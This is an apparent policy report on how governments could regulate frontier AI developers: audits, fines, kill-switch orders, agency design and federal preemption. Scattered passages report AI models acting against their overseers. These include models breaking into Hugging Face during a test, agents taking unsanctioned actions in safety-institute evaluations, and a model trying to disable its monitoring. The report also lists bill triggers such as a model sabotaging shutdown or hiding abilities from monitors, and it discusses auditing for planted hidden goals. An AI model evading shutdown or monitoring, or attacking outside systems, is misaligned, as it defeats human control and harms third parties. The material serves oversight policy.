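Under the new arrangements, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. Some auditors worked under the old and new arrangements at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that didn't choose and pay them, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. The plants responded by cutting pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, but the worst polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations.

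The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one mattered. Random assignment without re-measurement might have achieved much less.

### Re-measuring a model

Governments could copy the changes to assignment and payment fairly easily. They could fund the audits with a levy on developers, and officials could choose auditors from licensed firms with no conflict of interest. With so few companies at the frontier, rotating auditors every few years would probably make more sense than reassigning them often by lottery. Each new auditor needs time to learn the company's systems, and each change exposes the company's secrets to more people.

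The second measurement is harder to copy for AI models. Two competent engineers with the right instruments will get roughly the same figure for the density of smoke, but no instrument measures a model's hidden tendencies. An official could catch lazy or dishonest work by checking whether an auditor read the logs it claims to have read, or by having another team rerun a test on a saved copy of the model. But if two auditors agree that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer, both may have missed the same thing.

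Officials could get around part of this problem by testing auditors on models with a flaw planted in advance. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could only query the model and had no access to its weights or training data, failed. A regulator could set licensed auditors similar exercises and suspend those that repeatedly miss the flaw. A planted goal may well be easier to find than one that arose by accident, so a good score would show skill and effort but wouldn't prove that the auditor's verdict on a real model is right.

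Gujarat's auditors also had a numerical limit to compare their readings with, and the regulator could punish plants that exceeded it. An honest report on an AI model would achieve much less without such a limit or a regulator that could enforce it.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Even when experts can recognise a defect, the regulator may never learn of it. The FAA let Boeing run a unit of its own employees who certified parts of its aircraft on the agency's behalf. For the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. False signals triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

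According to the House transportation committee's final report on the 737 MAX (2020), a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of the flight-control software MCAS, and the pilot called the outcome catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had experienced undue pressure.

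Delegation had coexisted with a good safety record for decades, and an outside auditor is less exposed to pressure from the developer than an employee is. But an auditor that gets most of its income from one developer is in a similar position to Boeing's employees, and its staff may hope to work for that developer.

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA now has to approve each person who acts on its behalf, and manufacturers face penalties if they interfere with these people. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA can't delegate decisions on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. But in 2024 an expert panel set up under the Act reported that, although Boeing had reorganised the unit that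 acts for the FAA, managers still had opportunities to retaliate against its staff, for instance through pay.

### How to set up the audits

Private auditors can do much of the checking if the developer neither chooses them nor controls their pay. In the earlier example, an auditor that the developer can't dismiss no longer risks losing $6 million by being honest, so even a small chance of exposure would deter leniency. The Gujarat trial supports this change more directly than any other, and neither federal bill makes it. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports compulsory audits. Whether developers would still support them if officials picked the auditor is a fair test of how much scrutiny they want.

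Officials would have to recheck a random sample of each auditor's work, test auditors with exercises that contain planted flaws, and publish the results. This takes far fewer people than auditing every developer, but a government that hires private auditors still needs its own experts to do it. Officials should also decide how much risk is acceptable, and review any new kind of danger themselves before delegating that review, as the FAA now must with critical design features.

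Officials might assign a friendly auditor to a company they like and a hostile one to a company they don't. Choosing auditors by lottery from the qualified firms would make this harder, even if few firms qualified.

The law also has to specify what happens after an unfavourable report. The simplest rule would give the developer a deadline to either make the recommended fix or persuade officials that the auditor is wrong. Missing the deadline would be a breach.

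## Which penalties and orders would change a developer's decision?

A fine deters a company only if breaking the rule costs more than it brings in. The economist Gary Becker set out the reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). If officials catch and fine a breach with probability *p*, and the fine is *F*, a company that cares only about money will obey the rule when

*p* × *F* ≥ *G*,

where *G* is its gain from the breach. If officials catch only one breach in four, the fine has to be at least four times the gain.

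The EU can fine a frontier developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, or about 11 days of revenue. Even if officials catch every breach, the fine can't deter a shortcut worth more than the fine itself. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue would pay at most $900 million. With a one-in-four chance of detection, its expected fine would be at most $225 million, which is less than three days of revenue. Daily penalties can be weaker still. A penalty of $250,000 a day would be about 0.3% of the $82 million the same company takes in each day.

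These comparisons understate the effect of a fine because they use revenue rather than profit. If the company keeps a fifth of its revenue as profit, $900 million is about 55 days of profit. The company can also lose customers, government contracts and staff because of a fine, but those losses depend on people hearing about the breach and having a good alternative.

### The fines in current laws

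The table shows how long a company with $30 billion in annual revenue would take to bring in revenue equal to the highest fine in each of five jurisdictions. The state figures come from Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* for California, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Illinois's governor signed that act in early July, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same penalties for the final version. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists the breaches that can lead to a fine in South Korea.

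| | Highest fine | Time to earn it | What the company can be fined for |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days | Breaking the Act's rules, withholding information or access to a model, ignoring a requested measure |
| California | $1 million per violation | 18 minutes | A missing or inadequate document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident, a breach of its own safety framework |
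| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 18 minutes, then 53 | The same as in California |
| Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 18 minutes, then 53 | The same as in California, or having no independent audit |
| South Korea | 30 million won (about $21,000) | 22 seconds | Missing transparency notices, having no local representative, defying a corrective order |

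Only the EU's maximum fine increases with the size of the company. Christoph notes that it is lower than the 6% maximum in the Digital Services Act and the 4% maximum in the EU's data protection law.

Earlier versions of the state bills had higher fines. California's legislators cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York's original bill allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The company in the table takes in $30 million of revenue in less than nine hours.

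The size of a fine depends largely on how courts count violations. The Great American AI Act draft would have treated each day as a separate violation, so a year-long breach could have cost $365 million. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state laws have no clear daily limit, and prosecutors might be able to allege several violations for a single day.

New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, although the rule is worded like a licence requirement.

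South Korea's fines are nearly symbolic, and the International Trade Administration reports that the government will generally not impose them for at least the first year. But the science ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). A suspension would cost a large developer far more than a $21,000 fine.

Legislators could tie the fine to the developer's gain from a breach instead of setting a fixed maximum. US criminal law already allows fines of up to twice the gain or loss from an offence. A fine of twice the gain meets Becker's condition for deterrence if officials catch at least half of all breaches.

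### When the damage is larger than the company

A company can't pay more than it owns, so if it might cause more harm than it could pay for, it has too little reason to prevent that harm. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

In the first section's example, a developer worth $500 billion ran a 2% risk of a $5 trillion disaster. Suppose a $30 billion precaution would remove that risk. It would save the world $100 billion on average, but it would save the shareholders only $10 billion. They would be better off not paying for it, even if they knew the victims would win every lawsuit. A developer could reduce its exposure further by moving its riskiest work to a subsidiary with few assets.

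Officials can avoid much of this problem by fining a company for the breach before any disaster happens, while it can still pay. The fine then has to be large relative to the company's gain from the breach, rather than the harm a disaster would cause. The developer in the example gained $20 billion by releasing its model early. If officials caught half of such breaches, they would need a fine of $40 billion to offset that gain. A $500 billion company could pay that, but none of the laws in the table allows a fine close to that size.

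Liability is more useful for smaller harms. Victims know what they have lost, and a court can judge a company's conduct even if no legislature has written a rule about it. Victims can't sue under the New York and Illinois laws, but they can still bring other legal claims. The developer can then argue that someone else was responsible, which will often be plausible if a criminal used the model.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when a model does modest damage in a way that could have become a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the risk of the catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. But a jury would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, which expert evaluators already find very hard. The US Supreme Court has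 also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so a small accident could not support a very large award.

Compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to check a developer's precautions. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, US nuclear operators must buy $500 million of private cover for each site, and if an accident costs more, all of them contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in its competitors' safety. A similar pool might make frontier developers more willing to report one another's dangerous practices.

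But $16 billion is only about 0.3% of a $5 trillion disaster. Insurers would also struggle to price a risk that nobody can measure. If they charged careful and careless developers the same, insurance could make developers less careful, because the insurer would pay for their accidents.

### Orders that take away the gain

An order can work where a fine doesn't, because it removes the gain from the breach. If officials make a developer withdraw a model the day after a reckless release, the developer loses most of the benefit of releasing early, and nobody has to calculate that benefit. A company with only one product would lose as much revenue in 11 days off the market as it would pay under the EU's maximum fine. In June, Anthropic's Fable was unavailable for more than twice the length of the average working week, without the US government having to fine anyone.

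Officials can often issue a corrective order, which is narrower than a withdrawal and requires the company to fix a particular fault, such as by finishing the tests it skipped. Under South Korea's rules for "high-impact" AI, a company faces a fine only if it defies such an order, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026). That is fair to a company that made an honest mistake, but it also lets a company knowingly break the rule without being fined until the order arrives.

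If a developer won't obey, officials could order its suppliers to cut off its computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from other companies. The order would have to name particular accounts or machines, because shutting down a whole data centre would also hurt the supplier's other customers. This would work less well against Google, which owns its data centres.

Fines and withdrawals mostly hurt shareholders, while the executive who took the risk may already have collected a bonus and left. Personal liability addresses this. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a chief executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report can go to prison for up to 20 years. US law sometimes goes further and punishes executives for problems they had the authority to prevent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's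 president on this basis over rats in a warehouse, though his fine was only $250.

Sarbanes-Oxley is the better model for frontier AI. Experts disagree so much about the risks that an executive could easily make an honest mistake, and threatening prison for such mistakes would discourage useful releases and candid records. Criminal penalties make more sense for executives who lie to officials, hide test results or knowingly defy an order. The law should bar companies from reimbursing their fines.

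### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

In an emergency, officials may have only hours to act, so the law should settle in advance which orders they can give and to whom. On 23 July, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill for this purpose, days after OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face break-in (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*).

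The US Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the sponsor's text of 13 July, would give the power to the secretary of homeland security. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if they offer these systems to others through an interface or hosted service. A company that used its models only internally would be exempt. It is less clear whether the secretary could act on an unreleased model at a company that sells a different one.

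The secretary could issue an order after any of four kinds of incident:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage;
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

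The last of these is so broad that it could include fairly ordinary malfunctions. Yet the bill might not cover the Hugging Face break-in, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its models at the time. Officials could argue that the test stopped being a test once the models attacked a real company. Legislators could remove the doubt by excluding only incidents that stay inside the test environment.

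A bigger problem is that the secretary can issue an emergency order only after an incident. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's July text requires the secretary to determine first that an incident "has occurred". So an inspector who learned that a developer was about to give a dangerous model open internet access could not get an emergency order to prevent it.

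The bill is better on what the secretary can order. A company would have to be able to stop its model from answering, block particular users or shut the model down. The department would also consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. These matter because hospitals or power companies may depend on the model. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records so that investigators could learn what went wrong. Officials would have to verify that the company had obeyed.

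A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the order would stand. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would have no expiry date, so a mistaken one could last until a court ruled on it. Legislators could make each order lapse after perhaps two weeks unless a judge extended it.

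A company that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, about a quarter of what a company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in each day. If the model earned more than $20 million a day after running costs, ignoring the order would be more profitable than obeying it. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue. Executives who defied a judge's order could then go to jail for contempt, a threat that is probably more important than the fine.

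### What an order can do once the weights are out

A shutdown order affects only the copies of a model that the company controls. If the company has published the weights, people around the world may have downloaded them, and those people can remove the safeguards.

Officials can still make the model harder to use by ordering websites to stop distributing the weights and cloud companies to stop running the model. These orders would stop many casual users, because the largest models need expensive hardware. They would do little against a foreign government or a criminal group with its own machines, and they will become less effective as computing gets cheaper.

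If a thief has stolen a model's weights, shutting down the developer's own copy might help the thief, because defenders could lose a tool for finding the software flaws that the thief is using the stolen copy to look for. Regulators would usually do better to order the developer to close the security hole, warn likely targets and give defenders access to the model. None of these steps gets the weights back, so regulators have to issue orders about security and release before the weights leave the company.

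### When to escalate

A regulator with several penalties and orders has to decide which to use first. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave the best-known answer in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They recommend that officials start with persuasion and, if the company resists, move up to a warning, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the company's licence and finally its loss. Officials should ease off when the company cooperates. Most cases should end with persuasion or a warning, because companies know they could eventually lose their licence.

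This approach saves effort and doesn't treat a careful company like a reckless one. Christoph describes the AI Office's powers as a similar sequence. The US government had no such sequence in June, when it went straight from persuading Anthropic to the export order.

The approach works only if officials can tell whether a company is cooperating, and if the company believes they will escalate. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors kept adding findings without forcing the bank to act on them. The strongest penalty can be the least believable. If government agencies and hospitals use a model every day, its developer may reasonably doubt that officials will switch it off. Restricting one ability or pausing the next training run would disrupt customers much less, so a threat to do either is more credible.

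Frontier AI also develops too fast for officials to escalate penalties slowly. If they spent 30 days on each of six steps, they would take five months to reach the last one. A developer that released four models every seven weeks would release about 12 in that time. Each step therefore needs a short deadline, and officials should be able to start at a higher step when the violation is serious. A warning is enough for a late document, but if a company's agents are breaking into other people's computers, officials should suspend the agents before discussing the cause.

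Escalation is also difficult if different officials hold each power. In the United States, state attorneys general can seek fines, the Commerce Department controls exports, and the Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security issue emergency orders. A developer that ignored one of them might reasonably bet that the next wouldn't act.

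## Which national body should hold the powers?

Bills in Congress would give powers over frontier AI to the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and a new Department of AI. None of these bills has passed. The choice matters because a regulator's parent department usually influences its budget, leadership and priorities. The parent department also determines which experts and legal powers officials can use from the first day.

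### Five proposals in Congress

The table gives the latest reported step for each proposal. Each of the five must pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, or its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| Proposal | Where the body would sit | Who would run it | What officials could do | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schatz–Warner bill | Commerce Department | An AI safety board | Examine a model for 45 days before its release | A senator blocked a quick vote on 29 September |
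| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | An under secretary | Write rules, license verifiers, suspend a dangerous model | In committee from 23 July; update announced 19 November |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | The energy secretary | Test advanced systems and fine developers that deploy without taking part | Sponsors pressed for a vote in September |
| Senate talks | Undecided | Undecided | Block the release of a model they judge unsafe | Talks stalled in late September |
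| Sanders bill | A new Department of AI | A Cabinet secretary | Police the industry, under a permanent ban on superintelligence | Unveiled 23 September |

The full name of the Schatz–Warner bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Senator Mark Warner tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. Warner plans to keep trying. Brian Schatz, the bill's other main sponsor, thinks AI companies shouldn't regulate themselves, according to Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*.

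The FRONTIER Act is more detailed. Its under secretary would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the private verifiers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), officials could suspend a model's development, internal use or deployment in an emergency, provisionally for 45 days and then for 90 days under a final order. Because they could suspend internal use, they could act before a model's release. The developer could challenge the order in court.

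The July text gives much less detail about the office itself. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that one line in the definitions creates the under secretary, who would then have 180 days to set up most of the system. Trahan's November update would put an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, which should address part of this complaint. Under the July text, the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary. A group of senators proposed a similar under secretary in 2024, but that one would need Senate confirmation, according to the Office of Sen. Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

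The Senate talks involve Cruz, majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on what they were considering. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court.

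The two would fit together well, because a power to block releases needs a standard and the duty of care would supply it. But the negotiators hadn't agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Cruz as saying that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

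A bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department run a testing programme. The U.S. Senate text forbids deploying an advanced AI system without complying with the programme, and sets a fine of at least $1 million a day. In September the senators urged congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

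Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal goes furthest. His bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (roughly, AI far more capable than people) and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The department would still need good tests to tell when a system was about to become superintelligent.

### A new agency

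The best argument for a new agency is that it would have only one job. Congress learned the value of this from nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and regulated their safety, and critics came to believe that it put promotion ahead of safety. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The Commerce Department has a similar conflict. It runs a programme to promote exports of American AI, so the same secretary could be promoting a model abroad while deciding whether it is safe. A Department of AI would avoid this conflict, and its secretary could argue with the commerce and defence secretaries as an equal.

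The main drawback of creating a new agency is delay. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau took over its main powers a year later, even though many of its staff came from existing regulators. A frontier developer can release many models in a year. Legislators could reduce the delay by letting an existing office use the powers until the new agency is ready.

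### A unit in an existing department

A new unit in the Commerce Department could start sooner. The department already has CAISI, which tests models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, also values the department's decades of experience writing complex regulations. He argues that serious AI risks may require federal intervention within a few years, and that officials can't build the necessary expertise in a matter of months. Starting with modest duties is therefore worthwhile, even if the first officials do a poor job.

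The unit probably shouldn't sit in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where CAISI is now, because NIST develops measurements and technical standards and doesn't regulate anyone. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have moved CAISI out of NIST, given it $100 million a year and made it a regulator. But Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that later that month the House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law. The bill is by Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the June draft, and its text (House Science Committee, 2026) keeps CAISI in NIST and renames it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

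A centre that only tests models can stay in NIST, but one that licenses auditors and imposes penalties would change NIST's purpose and might make companies more guarded when they work with NIST on ordinary standards.

A unit in a department also depends on that department's secretary. Bullock observes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety. Lutnick used a drastic power against Anthropic in June, but an official who intervenes once under pressure may not put much effort into routine supervision.

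### A security agency

Some tests require classified knowledge. A tester has to know how nuclear weapons work to judge whether a model's answer would help somebody build one, and the Energy Department employs people with that knowledge. The NSA has similar expertise in cyber operations. Both also have experience protecting information from foreign spies, which matters if developers have to hand over their models' weights.

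Secrecy makes these agencies poor general regulators, though. Developers can't follow a classified standard unless officials explain it to them, and the public can't tell whether officials apply it fairly. The NSA also exploits software flaws to collect intelligence, so it may want to use a model that finds them. Neither agency's traditional expertise covers a model that deceives its own developer or resists correction.

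A civilian regulator could instead ask the NSA and the Energy Department specific questions, such as whether a model gives useful help with a particular weapon. The agencies would run the classified tests and give the regulator an answer it could act on without revealing the secrets behind it.

### Several sector regulators

Sector regulators know their industries and already have staff, legal powers and relationships with the companies, so a government that relies on them doesn't have to build much.

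Most governments without a frontier developer have taken this route. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU. About four in five of the public bodies it mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI. These bodies mostly impose duties on the people and companies that use AI, because they already regulated those users.

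Schwab and colleagues examined four areas of AI policy: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen jurisdictions had rules or policies in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions covered uses of AI nearly four times as often as a system's capabilities, so officials usually can't act until somebody causes harm.

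These governments may have had little choice, since they can't license companies in California. The United States can license them, and it has more reason to regulate development directly. No sector regulator was an obvious choice to supervise OpenAI's July test, in which its models broke into Hugging Face. Sector regulators should keep responsibility for AI in hospitals and banks, but another body has to supervise the developers.

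For the United States, a unit in the Commerce Department but outside NIST looks like the best starting point. It could use existing staff, take on powers before a new agency could open, and ask the security agencies for help with classified tests. If the department's interest in promoting American AI began to distort regulatory decisions, Congress could move the unit into an independent agency, as it did with nuclear regulation.

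### Should the body that tests models also punish?

A company usually speaks more freely to someone who can't fine it. In 1975 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report their own near misses, but many were reluctant because the FAA could also punish them. The next year NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, began collecting the reports and removing the names before the FAA saw them.

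Engineers at a frontier developer have similar reasons to keep quiet. If they tell a government tester that their model tried to disable its monitoring, they may help the tester find a serious problem but also provide evidence against their employer. Testers who don't punish can also investigate something strange before anyone has decided whether it breaks a rule.

Drug regulation, by contrast, supports giving evaluators the power to act, since Carpenter and Ezell credit the FDA's veto for much of the quality of drug trials. A tester with no power can be ignored, and Schwab and colleagues found that governments had given almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample the power to act on what they found.

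An earlier Warner bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), shows how separation can go wrong. It would divide the work among several bodies:

- a board in NIST, made up of officials and outside experts, would work out which capabilities pose a serious risk;
- the NSA would get access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release;
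- the head of NIST would report a developer that didn't provide this access to the attorney general;
- the attorney general could seek a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

This bill requires developers to give the NSA access to their models, but the security guidance that follows from the tests is voluntary. If the tests showed that a model was extremely dangerous, the bill would still allow its developer to release it three weeks later.

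Even the duty to provide access is weak. Before taking action, the attorney general must give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and submit it for testing. A developer could therefore release a model without telling the NSA, wait to be caught and still avoid the fine by complying within the seven days. The minimum daily fine is also less than the $30 billion company in the previous section would bring in every two minutes.

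Legislators can keep testing separate from the regulator and still ensure that the results are acted on. The regulator should be able to make developers give the testers access, and should receive the results of every compulsory test. If the testers report a severe danger, the regulator should have to decide within a few days whether to restrict the model, and give written reasons if it does nothing. Developers could still get some protection from fines for problems they promptly volunteer and then fix.

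### Britain has testers but no frontier regulator

Britain has kept the study of advanced AI models separate from their regulation since 2023. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the new institute, now called the AI Security Institute, "is not a regulator". It would study advanced models and inform policy, while existing regulators handled AI in their own sectors.

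Two advantages of this arrangement are that developers give the institute access voluntarily and that it can concentrate on research instead of building legal cases. Anthropic let the institute help test Fable's safeguards before the June launch, but no British official could have stopped the launch if the tests had gone badly.

Testing can also cause accidents that someone other than the tester should investigate. In July 2026 the institute published an account of agents that took unsanctioned action during its own tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded 19 such events across ten evaluation runs. If the institute were also the regulator, it would have to judge its own precautions while punishing developers for similar failures.

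But the argument for separating testers from a regulator holds only if a regulator exists. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in November 2024 that the government would legislate to make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and to give the institute more independence. No bill has appeared yet. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026, but the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

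That order is hard to justify for testing, because Britain could give the institute a legal right of access now and change the details if countries later agreed on common principles. Burnham would also find it easier to negotiate if Britain had already tried the rules it was recommending.

### Should federal law override the states?

In the United States, Congress also has to decide whether federal law should displace the state laws. This displacement, called preemption, has divided people who otherwise agree on what a federal regulator should do.

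The best argument for one national rule is that a developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere. If one state requires an extra month of testing before release, a developer may delay the model for the whole country, and voters elsewhere would live with a rule made by legislators they didn't elect. By contrast, a state can raise its minimum wage without changing wages in other states. The federal government can also use classified information and negotiate with other countries, which no state can do well.

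Supporters of a single national rule often complain about a patchwork of state regulations. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) cites this as one reason for the FRONTIER Act. For now the complaint isn't very convincing on frontier safety, because the California, New York and Illinois laws share much of the same text. Their different reporting deadlines are a nuisance, but frontier AI companies are large enough to manage them. The patchwork could become a serious problem if ten states each required different tests.

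The alternative is a federal minimum that states may exceed. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked the Senate for this in a letter on 16 September, arguing that Congress shouldn't replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. They also wanted the government, rather than AI companies, to set binding safety standards.

States have also acted when Congress didn't. Bullock notes that the June draft took some of its transparency rules almost word for word from California's SB 53. If Congress had barred state laws two years earlier, it would have had much less to copy and no experience of how such rules work.

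The administration has tried to discourage state laws without waiting for Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, it threatened to withhold federal funds from states over their AI rules. Schatz called it dangerous to discourage states from protecting people, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. He has proposed a separate bill, the GUARDRAILS Act, to stop the order from taking effect.

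### Bullock's like-for-like exchange

Bullock proposes a compromise in which Congress would override a state law only by replacing it with a federal law on the same subject. Federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports would replace state rules on those subjects, and states could still regulate everything else.

The June draft would have displaced far more state law. For three years, it would have barred state laws "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the tech industry group NetChoice supported the effort in general but disliked its "aggressive auditing regime". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presented the draft as a way to turn the leading state laws into national standards. But Bullock thinks courts would have applied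 the ban to many laws with no federal replacement.

He reasons that judges often look at what a law does, whatever its drafters call it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court considered a California law that, among other things, banned the sale of meat from pigs that couldn't walk. Federal law stopped states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. California argued that it was regulating sales, but the Court held that the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses and struck it down.

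A similar argument could defeat a state law on chatbots. Suppose a state forbids companies from offering a chatbot that has sexual conversations with children, and a developer can comply only by changing how it trains the model. A court might decide that the state is in effect regulating development. Bullock expected the draft to displace parts of Texas's AI law, California's rules on disclosing training data and Colorado's AI law. He wasn't sure whether it would displace chatbot laws such as Idaho's.

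The three approaches would treat new state rules differently. In this example, a federal law already requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours but has no rules on child safety.

| | State requires reports within 24 hours | State adopts a child-safety rule that affects training |
|---|---|---|
| One national rule for all AI development | Not allowed | Probably not allowed |
| Like-for-like exchange | Not allowed | Allowed |
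| Federal minimum | Allowed | Allowed |

Bullock worried more about the draft's effect on future state laws than on existing ones. State legislators would probably have wanted stronger rules from 2027 to 2029 as models became more dangerous, and the draft would have stopped them. Congress passes AI laws so rarely that the country might have been stuck with the rules of 2026. Bullock therefore thought the draft would do more harm than good unless amended, even though he considered its safety provisions the best anyone had proposed in Congress.

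The FRONTIER Act is much closer to a like-for-like exchange. The July bill would stop states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at the AI auditing group AVERI, welcomed the narrower preemption in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. According to the same outlet, the consumer group Public Knowledge endorsed the bill after opposing the June draft. Public Knowledge later also signed the September letter asking for a federal minimum, so at least one group seems able to accept either approach.

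A fair exchange also depends on timing. If state audit rules lapsed when Congress passed the bill, before any federal official had licensed a verifier, developers might have no audit duty for a year or more. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement applies, and restoring it if the federal office stops doing its job. State attorneys general could also enforce the federal rules, as they already can with federal law on children's online privacy. Developers would then have one set of requirements, and a commerce secretary who had lost interest in enforcing them couldn't keep every case out of court.

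## What would keep the regulator competent, independent and lawful?

A legislature could grant every power in the previous sections and still end up with a bad regulator. The regulator might lack people who understand the models, or its officials might gradually adopt the companies' view of the risks. A government could also use the regulator to punish critics and reward friends. This became harder to prevent in the United States in June, when the Supreme Court gave presidents more control over independent agencies.

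### How small the current bodies are

The table compares the main public bodies that work on frontier AI with three older US regulators. The figures for the older regulators are rounded and are for 2024.

| | Staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140 | €46.5 million to start with |
| CAISI (United States) | – | $10 million to $15 million a year |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | About 250 | £60 million a year |
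| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 2,800 | $0.9 billion a year |
| Federal Aviation Administration, safety staff only | More than 7,000 | $1.7 billion a year |
| Food and Drug Administration | About 18,000 | Nearly $7 billion a year |

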